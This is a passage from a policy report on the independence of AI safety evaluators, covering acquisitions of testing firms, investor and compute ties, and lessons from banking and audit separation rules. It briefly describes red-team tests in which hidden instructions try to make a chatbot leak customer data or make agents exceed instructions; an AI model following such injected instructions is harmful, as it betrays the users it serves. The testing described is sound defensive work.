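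Red Hat says Chatterbox Labs' software measures AI risk numerically to help organisations check whether their models are safe and comply with regulations. Red Hat belongs to IBM, which sells cloud services and trains its own models, so Red Hat's purchase of Chatterbox Labs put a cloud provider, a developer and a toolmaker under one owner. Statsig matters much less here, because its customers mainly use it to learn which version of a product people prefer.

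The firms acquired in these deals have mostly been toolmakers. The clearest exception is Faculty, which did safety work for the UK's AI Security Institute before Accenture bought it. Accenture is not an AI developer, but it promotes Anthropic's products while assessing Anthropic.

Virtue AI's three co-founders and other staff joined Meta in June 2026. Meta didn't buy the company, so a search of share registers might not have revealed the deal. *Meta hired an AI safety team* (People Matters) describes the terms as undisclosed. Virtue's software attacked its customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and blocked risky behaviour while they were running. The company had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The deal could therefore have deprived two of Meta's rivals and a government of an outside tester's expertise, although no report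 establishes whether any of them still used Virtue by June. Meta let the team go about four months later because their working styles had clashed, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*.

### Promptfoo under OpenAI

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Its software tests applications built on AI models, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), a developer writes a file containing prompts, the expected answers and the criteria for scoring them. The software sends the prompts to one or more models and scores the answers using fixed rules or an automated grader. The bank could test whether a message with a hidden instruction makes its chatbot reveal another customer's balance. It could run the same test on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models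 before deciding which to buy, and repeat it after every update.

This made Promptfoo useful for comparing developers, even though it didn't publish safety assessments of them. TinyFish, an AI software company, counted more than 60 supported model providers and noted that the software ran on the user's own machine by default. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised $23.6 million.

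OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. Frontier's automated tests would look for hidden instructions, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, leaked data, misused tools and agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI also promised to keep developing the free, open-source version, and Webster and D'Angelo promised that this version would continue to support a diverse range of providers and models. Neither announcement specified how long these promises would last or who could enforce them.

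OpenAI seems to have kept them so far. Promptfoo's project page describes it as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. *Promptfoo* (Cankurt, updated November 2026) lists Anthropic and Google among the providers the tool supports, and also lists recent releases. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, while Promptfoo lets users store tests with their own code and run them locally, so users who moved became less dependent on OpenAI in that respect.

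TinyFish accepts that building tests into the platform will make testing more frequent, but worries that whoever owns the testing software influences which failures people look for. OpenAI could benefit from that influence without falsifying any scores. For example, it could add a test for a newly discovered weakness in a rival's models within a week, but take three months to add one for a weakness in its own.

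Outsiders could check for this because the code is public. They could list weaknesses researchers had reported in models from OpenAI and its competitors, then compare how long Promptfoo took to add a test for each. The licence also lets dissatisfied users start a rival version, although they would have to pay people to maintain it. Neither safeguard covers the paid version, which has extra features that are not part of the free code.

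### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI sold training data, ranked models on public leaderboards and had the US AI Safety Institute's authorisation to evaluate models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, up from $13.8 billion.

Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, but the two companies are closer than that suggests. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* cited a person familiar with the terms who said Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled Scale. By December 2026 Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). If Newcomer's source was right, a senior Meta executive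 gained voting control of Scale.

Several of Scale's biggest customers quickly began looking for alternatives after Meta invested in the company. The Star's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports that Google planned to leave, Microsoft was pulling back and xAI was looking to leave. Customers often gave Scale confidential data and prototypes to work on, and they feared Meta would learn their research plans. OpenAI left too, but not necessarily because of Meta's investment. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had begun reducing its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised data.

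Scale's competitors said customers suddenly wanted neutral suppliers. VnExpress reports that Turing's chief executive said the company had secured $50 million in potential contracts within two weeks, and that Handshake's said demand had tripled overnight. Both had an interest in making Scale look compromised, and Turing's $50 million was not yet revenue. Google's decision to leave Scale, a major supplier, is stronger evidence of the demand.

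The market gives evaluators some protection against ties to their clients' competitors but very little against ties to the clients themselves. This is because customers have no reason to leave an evaluator for being too lenient with them, as they would if it might leak their secrets to a rival. If Meta bought half of an evaluator that tested Google's unreleased models, Google would probably stop using it. Meta might be happy to keep using it, though the public would have the most reason to object to Meta being tested by a firm it half owned.

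Scale survived by moving investment from labelling data to building AI applications for businesses and public bodies. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports revenue of just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a Scale blog post by Mohamed from November 2026, draws on dozens of projects to advise government agencies on how much of an AI system to build and how much to buy. A government client would now be paying Scale to install AI, which creates a different conflict of interest if the client also asks Scale to assess that AI.

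Scale's evaluation business seems to have continued after the deal, at least for a while. In September 2025 Scale released SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult test of programming ability. In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, according to Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, says the team's specialists also help leading developers evaluate models. Scale says it is still investing in the work and is restructuring to suit its customers.

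Forbes's revenue figure combines evaluation with the rest of Scale's business, so it can't show whether developers stopped trusting Scale as an evaluator. Customers' departures also don't show that Scale favoured Meta's models on its leaderboards. Researchers could test for favouritism by comparing the models' positions on Scale's leaderboards with their positions on similar ones run by other organisations, before and after June 2025. They would need enough Meta releases in both periods, and would have to allow for Scale choosing different tests.

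### What a small firm gets from a buyer

Founders have ordinary reasons to sell. Forrester points to tight budgets among the security managers who buy these tools, and to national rules that a start-up with few staff can't easily meet in every country. A large buyer brings lawyers, existing customers and the money a testing company needs to keep operating. Security companies can add model tests to products that thousands of businesses already use, many of which would never have signed a separate contract with a start-up.

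This is a strong defence of most deals in the table. It applies less well to evaluators that publish safety opinions, because a buyer's sales staff can help distribute a tool but can't make a public assessment more believable. An evaluator can sometimes raise capital without an owner, as METR has through donations, though a lesser-known one might not be able to.

The sales may also leave fewer independent firms for governments to license later. Toolmakers' engineers already know how to attack models and record the results, so some of these firms could have become safety evaluators if mandatory audits had created a market. Others would have gone bankrupt or joined a developer anyway. A list of completed deals can't show how many firms belong in each group, and it omits any purchase or hire that neither side announced.

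### Cloud providers and other common owners

Cloud providers already own large stakes in several developers. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud providers had received equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue. They had also received various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Some agreements also gave the investors sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others.

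After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the for-profit company, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic earlier in 2025, according to court documents, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to the company by the end of 2024. Later share sales have probably reduced these percentages, but Microsoft's investments alone connect it to two competing frontier developers.

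A cloud provider that owned part of both an evaluator and a developer would usually have far more money at stake in the developer. Suppose it owned 20 per cent of an evaluator worth $200 million and 10 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion. Its stake in the evaluator would be worth $40 million, and its stake in the developer $50 billion. If a critical report lowered the developer's value by just 1 per cent, the cloud provider would lose $500 million, more than twelve times the value of its stake in the evaluator. It would therefore gain from a lenient report even if the resulting scandal bankrupted the evaluator, provided the scandal didn't also hurt the developer. An evaluator's concern for its reputation is a much weaker safeguard against lenient reports when its owner has this incentive.

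Before Meta's big investment in Scale, the company's backers already included Amazon, Nvidia and Meta itself, according to TRT World's *Meta eyes over $10B deal with Scale AI in tech investment* (2025). Scale, the first private company that the US institute authorised to evaluate models, thus had one developer, Meta, among its shareholders and shared another shareholder, Amazon, with Anthropic. Nothing suggests that these investors influenced its evaluations, but an official who looked only for a controlling owner would have missed these ties.

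Goodfire is tied to Anthropic through two investors, Menlo Ventures and Anthropic itself. Menlo's *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* explains that Menlo first invested through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. Menlo then led Goodfire's $50 million round in April 2025 and took a board seat. Anthropic also joined that round, and Menlo described this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code* puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round, but says it came through the fund. Menlo also owns shares in Anthropic, so its seat on Goodfire's board probably matters more than Anthropic's small investment.

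According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company invested in Goodfire because it believed that studying models' inner workings was among the best ways to make them understandable and controllable. That is a plausible reason for such a small investment. Goodfire is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's money, since it has raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Work-Bench, one of its investors.

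Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic and Menlo would gain if Goodfire were too harsh on OpenAI, the reverse of the usual worry about lenient evaluators, or if it passed on what it learned there. OpenAI has strong reason to guard against both, and its rules for embedded assessors include a section on disclosing conflicts of interest. If Anthropic hired Goodfire to assess its own models, the same shareholdings would give Goodfire a reason to be lenient, and Anthropic would have much less reason to object.

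Venture capital firms can be common owners too. Andreessen Horowitz, which backed Vals AI and Promptfoo, has also invested in OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, so it may profit when some of the models Vals AI tests do well. Venture firms often invest across an industry without trying to coordinate the companies they back, and Andreessen Horowitz may be doing the same. Private companies generally don't publish full lists of their shareholders, so outsiders can't count how many evaluators share an investor with a developer.

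### Computing credits

Apollo, like Transluce, will run its tests at OpenAI on computing power that OpenAI supplies, under terms that thezvi quotes. Transluce has disclosed that OpenAI must also approve each Transluce team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Some of this dependence is unavoidable. A developer won't let an unreleased model leave its own computers, so evaluators have to test it there, and it would be odd to charge a nonprofit for the computing time. The developer can still limit the number of tests. Measuring a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations takes far more computing power than measuring one that appears once in ten. An evaluator with a small allowance might honestly report that it found nothing, and unless the report stated how many conversations the evaluator had run, it would look much like one based on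 a thorough search.

An evaluator doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test a released model, because it can buy access like any other customer. Free credits are convenient, but an evaluator that builds its yearly plans around them can find it hard to give them up. A grant that the evaluator could spend with any provider would pay for the same tests without tying the evaluator to one. Few evaluators publish the value of the credits they receive, so outsiders can't tell whether the credits cover 2 per cent of a testing budget or most of it.

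### Audit firms that sell AI

The large accounting firms have the staff, offices and professional rules to compete for mandatory AI audits, and all of the Big Four already have business ties to the AI industry. In May 2024, PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and its largest customer. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff. KPMG committed $2 billion in 2023 to Microsoft's cloud and AI services, and Ernst & Young is a client of Scale AI. Accenture, which is not one of the Big Four, formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 people to use Claude.

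These ties differ in strength. A firm that only buys a developer's software can switch to a competitor, so the developer has little financial hold over it. A reseller earns money when customers choose that developer's models. A consultant that has trained thousands of people to install one company's products falls between the two, because a damaging report could leave it with skills that fewer clients want.

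These firms may be useful evaluators because they know how businesses use AI in practice, which a laboratory test can miss. They also have ties to different developers, so PwC might be a reasonable auditor for Anthropic and Deloitte for OpenAI. But consultants like to offer clients a choice of models, and each new alliance leaves a firm with one fewer developer it can audit without a conflict of interest. If PwC started reselling Claude next year, it would have a commercial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

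## How separation rules lasted or eroded in other industries

If independence rules stopped the Big Four from auditing any developer whose models they sell, developers could run out of large auditors, and regulators would face pressure to make exceptions. In American banking, Congress separated banks from securities firms in 1933, regulators gradually made exceptions that let them recombine, and Congress repealed much of the separation in 1999. In financial auditing, Congress banned auditors in 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and that ban still holds. But the big audit firms, of which only four remain, have large consulting businesses again.

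### Banks and securities firms

In the 1920s large American banks had affiliates, companies under the same ownership, that sold shares and bonds. After the crash of 1929, a Senate investigation found that banks had sent depositors who wanted disinterested advice to these affiliates, which unloaded their own securities on them. Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* explains, the name Glass–Steagall refers to four of its sections:

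- Section 16 limited the securities business that a bank could do itself.
- Section 20 stopped a bank from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in securities.
- Section 21 stopped securities firms from taking deposits.
- Section 32 stopped banks and securities firms from sharing directors.

At first, anyone could see whether a company had complied with the rule separating banking from the securities business. J.P. Morgan & Co. did both, so it split into a bank, which kept the name, and a securities firm called Morgan Stanley, with separate boards and managers.

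But section 20 did not define "engaged principally". A company that earned a tenth of its revenue from new share issues was arguably not principally engaged in them. This ambiguity began to matter in the 1970s, when inflation pushed market interest rates above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors. Savers moved their money into funds run by securities firms. Those firms also helped large companies borrow without a bank. Banks asked their regulators for permission to compete.

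The courts mostly let the regulators decide. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a regulator that had allowed banks to sell a product much like a mutual fund, partly because the regulator had never explained how this was consistent with Glass–Steagall. The Court added that judges should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable interpretation of the law. After that, regulators attached long legal explanations to their approvals, and judges usually upheld the approvals.

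In 1987 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, let banks' parent companies own subsidiaries that underwrote restricted securities, meaning that they bought new issues and resold them to investors. This business could bring in no more than 5 per cent of a subsidiary's revenue. The Fed raised the limit to 10 per cent in September 1989, according to GAO (1990), and to 25 per cent in March 1997. Because the limit was a share of total revenue, a subsidiary could do more restricted business by adding permitted business, such as dealing in Treasury bonds:

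| Limit | From | Permitted revenue needed to earn $100 million from restricted securities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1987 | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | 1989 | $900 million |
| 25% | 1997 | $300 million |

Congress had not voted for any of these changes. It dropped provisions relaxing Glass–Steagall from a 1991 banking bill, and a later attempt at repeal failed. The San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* reports that the Fed itself then proposed easing the restrictions, and that the busiest subsidiaries were already close to the 10 per cent limit. The Fed justified the final increase by citing changes in the securities markets and its experience supervising the subsidiaries. Those may have been good reasons, but a limit does little to keep two businesses apart if the regulator raises it whenever firms approach it.

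The Fed had also imposed 28 "firewalls", rules on matters such as shared directors, loans to a securities affiliate's customers and the exchange of customer information. FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* describes how the Fed loosened these too. With the limit at 25 per cent, a bank could buy an established securities firm instead of building one slowly, and Bankers Trust bought Alex. Brown in 1997. By 1999 the Fed had approved applications involving at least 41 securities subsidiaries.

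### The Citicorp–Travelers merger

On 6 April 1998 Citicorp, a bank, and Travelers, an insurance and securities group, announced a merger that would create the world's largest financial company. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 did not allow a bank's parent to keep most of Travelers' insurance business. CNN Money (1998) reported that Sanford Weill, who ran Travelers, nevertheless thought the company was unlikely to have to sell anything. The report also quoted a prediction that the merger would show Congress that times had changed since 1933.

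The companies relied on a grace period. Any company that became a bank's parent automatically had two years to give up forbidden businesses, and the Fed could add three one-year extensions. Opponents, including Consumer Reports (1998), objected that the law did not permit a merger of this type and size. The Fed approved the merger in September, reasoning in its *Order Approving Formation of a Bank Holding Company* (Federal Reserve Board, 1998) that the grace period applied to every kind of business and that the forbidden ones would make up less than 20 per cent of the new company's revenue. It also concluded that it had no authority to refuse a merger that met the criteria in the law.

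The Board's conditions barred the merged company, Citigroup, from buying more forbidden businesses during the grace period and required its securities affiliates to meet the 25 per cent limit from the first day. The companies' lawyer told American Banker that the restrictions matched what the companies had proposed.

When Citicorp and Travelers merged in October 1998, the Fed's exceptions to Glass–Steagall already allowed for the securities business, though people often remember the merger as a breach of that act. The new company needed its grace period mainly for the insurance business. Congress had two to five years to change the law, or the world's largest financial company would have to break itself up. In November 1999 Congress passed the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32 of Glass–Steagall and let banks, insurers and securities firms share an owner.

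The merger probably hastened the repeal, but Congress had considered similar bills for years and might have passed one anyway. Citigroup spun off its property insurance business in 2002, which suggests the combination was less valuable than its founders had expected.

Sections 16 and 21 of the Glass-Steagall Act are still in force in amended form. A single company cannot both take deposits and underwrite most securities, but one owner can have a separate company for each. Congress repealed the rule against common ownership, which is the part of the act that resembles structural separation.

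Glass–Steagall is much weaker evidence on whether separation made banks safer. The 1933 Act also created federal deposit insurance, which gives depositors less reason to rush to withdraw their money, so historians can't easily distinguish the effect of separation from the effect of insurance. Canada never separated its banks this way and had less severe bank runs than the US in the 1930s.

### Enron's auditor

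Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts and losses. An investigation for Enron's board found that Andersen had failed in its professional duties. Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for work connected with the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), so it was auditing arrangements on which it had also advised.

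One of Andersen's managing partners dismissed the report as a "self-review" by directors trying to shift the blame, and the directors did have a motive to do so. It is also impossible to know whether Andersen would have been stricter without the consulting fees, since $25 million a year for the audit alone was a strong reason to keep the client happy. But research found that Indian credit-rating agencies favoured clients that bought other services from them, which makes it more reasonable to suspect that the consulting fees influenced Andersen.

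The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, forbids the auditor of a listed company to sell that company certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit, investment banking and legal services. The auditor may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves it in advance. Listed companies must also publish what they pay their auditor for audit and for other work, so anyone can look for a suspicious increase.

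These bans have lasted more than twenty years, probably partly because they are precise. A regulator can establish that an auditor kept its client's books without deciding what the auditor is "principally" engaged in. But the bans cover only services sold to audit clients, so an audit firm may sell the same services to everyone else and may own a consulting business of any size.

Most of the large firms were leaving consulting at the time. Ernst & Young (now EY) sold its consulting business to Cap Gemini in 2000, KPMG floated its own on the stock market in 2001, and PwC sold its consulting business to IBM in 2002. Andersen's original consulting arm broke away in 2000 and became Accenture, now Anthropic's embedded assessor. Andersen had already built a second consulting business by then, and the other firms eventually rebuilt theirs. The list of forbidden services did not prevent two later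 purchases. In 2009 Deloitte, which had kept its consultants, bought the American public-sector business of BearingPoint, the company KPMG had floated, and in 2014 PwC bought the strategy firm Booz & Company.

EY tried to separate again in 2022, when its leaders planned to turn consulting into an independent company that could sell services to businesses EY audited. The ban thus gave EY a commercial reason to split, though the law did not require it to. The plan collapsed in April 2023 after EY's American leaders objected, largely over how to divide the tax practice. Auditors need tax specialists to check a company's accounts, while consultants want to sell tax advice. A law requiring a similar split would have to settle the same dispute.

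### From eight large firms to four

Eight firms dominated auditing in 1988. Two mergers in 1989 left six, and the merger of Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand in 1998 left five. In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Its clients left, and it gave up auditing listed companies later that year, leaving four. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

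GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the four remaining large accounting firms, the Big Four, audited 78 per cent of American listed companies in 2002, and that those companies made 99 per cent of all listed companies' sales. In the study's survey, 88 per cent of large companies said they would not consider an auditor outside the Big Four. In a supplement with fuller survey results, GAO (2003) reported that some companies worried about how few alternatives the independence rules would leave them if they changed auditors.

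A large company that Deloitte audits might use PwC for internal audit and EY to design its accounting system. If it wants to replace Deloitte, only KPMG can start without first giving up other work for the company, so KPMG can charge more. A stricter rule on conflicts of interest would make this problem worse unless new firms entered the market.

A shortage of firms also makes regulators reluctant to ban one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping rich Americans evade tax through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department made the firm pay $456 million and agreed to drop the criminal charge if it met certain conditions. Prosecutors had seen Andersen collapse after it was criminally charged in 2002, and a conviction might well have destroyed KPMG too, leaving three large firms to audit nearly every big American company.

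Britain has the same problem of a concentrated audit market. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, reports in *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) that the Big Four earned 98 per cent of the audit fees paid by the 350 largest listed companies in 2024. Twenty-nine of those companies changed auditor that year, all from one Big Four firm to another. The FRC has since rehearsed the sudden failure of a large audit firm with the Bank of England and others.

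Smaller audit firms' share of audits of British public interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, rose from 22 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2024. But they earned only 9 per cent of the fees, because they mostly audit the smaller companies. Counting licensed firms would therefore exaggerate how many could replace a Big Four auditor at a major bank.

### Functional separation in Britain

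The FRC has tested a milder remedy on the Big Four. After several large companies failed, including the construction group Carillion in 2018, Britain's competition authority recommended dividing the firms' audit and consulting practices without breaking up the firms. The FRC published principles for this "operational separation" in 2020, and the firms had completed it by late 2024. Auditors and consultants still share a brand and an owner. The current rules, in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), include these:

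- A board with a majority of independent members oversees the audit practice and can object to the choice of its head.
- Audit work brings in at least 75 per cent of the practice's revenue.
- The practice publishes its own profit and loss account, and neither side of the firm subsidises the other for long.
- The practice pays a market price for help from tax and valuation specialists elsewhere in the firm.
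- Auditors earn nothing for sending business to the consultants.

The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) says the scheme "required the UK's four largest audit firms to voluntarily split" their practices, but the FRC had no legal power to insist. The government had promised legislation, including a reserve power to order full structural separation, but abandoned it in January 2026. *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (McDougall, 2026) gave three reasons: the cost to business, the lack of parliamentary time, and the improvement in audits since Carillion, which firms had made without a law.

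In *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, Gill replies that the FRC gets nearly 40 per cent of its income from voluntary contributions by those it regulates, and that its progress could be lost once politicians stop paying attention. The FRC is already trialling lighter checks, in which it fully reviews two of the four firms each year and the other two certify their own compliance. This is a reasonable way to save money on firms that have behaved well, but a decline in a firm's compliance could now go unnoticed for a year longer.

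The FRC judged all four firms "materially compliant" in their 2025 financial years and credits the scheme with improving audits. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* reports that inspectors found problems with ethics and independence in 36 per cent of the inspections that covered those areas, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. But these figures cover all the firms inspected, including many that never separated.

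CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), from a British audit policy centre, is also favourable but relies mainly on interviews with the firms and the outsiders on their audit boards. It concedes that the effect of separation is hard to isolate, because the firms also adopted a new quality management standard and invested in quality programmes, such as reviews of audits still under way, while the FRC changed how it supervises firms and enforces its rules. BDO and Forvis Mazars, the next largest firms, did not have to separate. Comparing their inspection results since 2020 with the Big Four's would be a rough test, though the firms differ in other ways.

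The separate accounts show that auditing can be profitable by itself, and at some firms it now outperforms consulting. This makes it harder to argue that audit firms need consulting income to survive.

### Investors buy into accounting firms

Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell later at a profit, have begun investing in accounting firms. American states generally require licensed accountants to own a majority of any firm that signs audits. Investors get around this rule by splitting the firm in two. In 2024, New Mountain Capital led a group of investors that bought a large stake in Grant Thornton's American business. The audit practice stayed in a firm owned by its accountants, while the investors bought into a second company that does tax and advisory work and provides services to the audit practice under contract.

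In Bloomberg Government's *Grant Thornton Leader Leveraged PE Deal to Raise Audit Bar* (2025), Grant Thornton's head of audit said the firm's private equity deal had brought more resources and better safeguards against conflicts of interest. Both may be true, but an audit practice that relies on an investor-owned company for its resources is less independent than it appears from its list of owners.

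By August 2026, about 20 of the 26 largest American accounting firms outside the Big Four had taken private equity money, been sold or moved to employee ownership, according to *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals* (Britton, 2026). In November, Grant Thornton completed its $5 billion purchase of CBIZ, which should make it the fifth-largest American firm. Larger mid-sized firms may give big companies more choice of auditor. But private equity funds own many other companies, and a firm may have to turn down audits of those in which its investor has a stake.

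Britain has responded by requiring firms that audit public interest entities, since 20 April 2026, to tell the FRC as early as possible about changes in ownership, restructurings and private investment. The FRC can then raise objections before a deal closes. The Fed also had advance notice of the Citicorp merger, but it believed the law gave it no grounds to refuse.

### The case for bright lines, and the cost

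*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) makes the best-known recent case for structural separation. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, was writing about companies such as Amazon, which runs a marketplace and competes with the merchants who depend on it. A conduct rule might require Amazon to rank its rivals' products fairly. To enforce it, an official would need to understand a ranking system that Amazon designed and keeps changing. If Amazon were banned from owning both businesses, the official would mainly need to know who owns what. Khan finds that American lawmakers separated industries in the past for several reasons, including ease of administration.

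The Fed's experience partly supports this argument. Because it had allowed common ownership, it needed 28 firewalls and had to supervise compliance with them. But Glass–Steagall began as the kind of rule Khan recommends, and it led to a dispute about percentages because it left two words undefined. A 1906 law on American railways had a similar loophole. It forbade them to carry goods they had produced, other than timber, but in 1909 the Supreme Court held that they could still own shares in a company whose coal they carried. A separation rule is easier to enforce than a conduct rule only if it defines ownership carefully.

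Critics of breakups, such as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, argue that splitting an integrated company can raise costs and hurt its customers. The separate firms may have to duplicate equipment and staff, and negotiate over work that colleagues used to share. For digital platforms, Hovenkamp prefers narrower remedies, such as requiring them to work with competing services. Glass–Steagall had a similar drawback, because banks could not offset losses on loans with profits from securities. British regulators chose functional separation partly so that auditors could keep working with their firms' tax and valuation specialists.

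This objection is serious where people need to share knowledge every day, but weaker where a separate firm can buy the same help. After 1933, a company could still borrow through both JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, although neither bank owned the other. The Big Four's British audit practices already pay market prices for their own specialists. They could hire outside specialists on similar terms, though they might wait longer and have to explain confidential matters to them.

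### Conditions that recur

Four conditions seem to have affected how well these rules lasted:

| Condition | Glass–Steagall | Sarbanes–Oxley service bans | British operational separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Clear for banks, vague for their affiliates | A list of forbidden services | Partly, since "lasting subsidy" requires judgement |
| A regulator able to refuse exceptions | The Fed chose to widen them, and had no power to deny the grace period | The audit oversight board may grant them case by case | The FRC relies on the firms' consent |
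| Enough suppliers | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage of ownership changes | Yes, but with a grace period of two to five years | No | Firms must report them |

The Fed eroded Glass–Steagall while the country had thousands of banks, so a rule can fail without a shortage of suppliers. KPMG's settlement suggests that a shortage matters more for penalties. The grace period for mergers probably did more damage than Congress expected. It was meant to allow time for orderly sales, but it also let a company complete a forbidden merger and then wait for Congress to legalise it.

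Glass–Steagall may also have needed defenders who stood to lose money without it. A securities trade group sued the banks' regulator because its members did not want to compete with banks, and it won in 1971. The public also had an interest in the separation, but few people would have paid for the lawsuit. By 1998 Travelers, which owned one of the largest securities firms, wanted to merge with a bank.

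These two histories cannot establish a general law. Both are mainly American, and both are famous because something went wrong, so they leave out rules that worked for decades without attracting attention. Inflation, new technology and lobbying all changed banking over the same years, so we cannot know whether the separation would have lasted under a stricter Fed in the 1990s. For a better test, researchers would compile a full list of separation rules in finance and in other industries such as railways, broadcasting and electricity. They would then score each rule, as first written, on the four conditions before checking how long it lasted.

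## Whether the rules for AI would survive a merger

Of the four conditions that seem to have mattered in banking and auditing, coverage of ownership changes is the easiest to check for AI in advance, since anyone can invent a deal and see whether the rules would cover it. The White House accord fails this test. Its six signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could therefore change owners halfway through the job. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start. The proposal is sensible, but it would not cover a shareholder who invests in the assessor a month later.

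The FRONTIER Act and California's AB 1405 offer more to test. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, may never pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was still hoping for a November hearing. But any later bill would probably borrow the Act's wording.

### A cloud provider buys 30 per cent of an evaluator

Suppose a cloud provider owns 14 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion, so its stake is worth $70 billion. The developer uses an evaluator worth $200 million, and the cloud provider pays $60 million for 30 per cent of it. The provider's stake in the developer is worth more than a thousand times its stake in the evaluator.

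The FRONTIER Act's audit clause would probably allow the evaluator to continue the yearly audit. It bars financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and here neither owns any of the other. An opponent could argue that the evaluator has an indirect interest through its new shareholder. But the audit clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't mention affiliates, which the text defines as companies linked to another by control. The text does use the term when it adds up a developer's revenue and when it lists who must obey an emergency order, and courts often treat an omission like that as deliberate. Even if a court read affiliates into the clause, stakes of 14 and 30 per cent might not amount to control.

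The opponent has a better argument in the same clause, which requires an "independent audit" that follows generally accepted auditing practices. If auditors came to accept that an evaluator is not independent when it shares an owner with the developer, the evaluator would not meet that requirement. But AI auditing has little settled practice yet, and the developer would be the first to decide whether the evaluator qualifies. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the work, but not among the firm's shareholders.

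An official could see the cloud provider's stake in the developer from the filings required by the Act, but not its link to the auditor. A large, privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, but the Act does not require such a list from the auditor. If the developer were publicly traded, it would have to name only owners of 50 per cent or more. The cloud provider would then not appear in the filing, although securities law would normally require the provider to report its stake elsewhere.

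The licensing clause, which requires independence from the whole AI industry, is much more likely to cover the deal. The Act doesn't define that industry, but it would be odd to exclude a company that rents computers to AI developers and owns a seventh of one of them. The Under Secretary might still decide that the stake doesn't compromise independence, for example because the cloud provider has promised not to vote its shares.

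Timing is a weakness here too, because the Act leaves it to regulations to say when a verifier must report a new owner. The verifier keeps its licence and its protection from lawsuits until the Under Secretary acts. Because that protection depends on whether the verifier held a licence at the time of the assessment, it would cover a lenient report from the months after the sale even if the Under Secretary later revoked the licence. The Under Secretary could still order another licensed verifier to check that report's findings.

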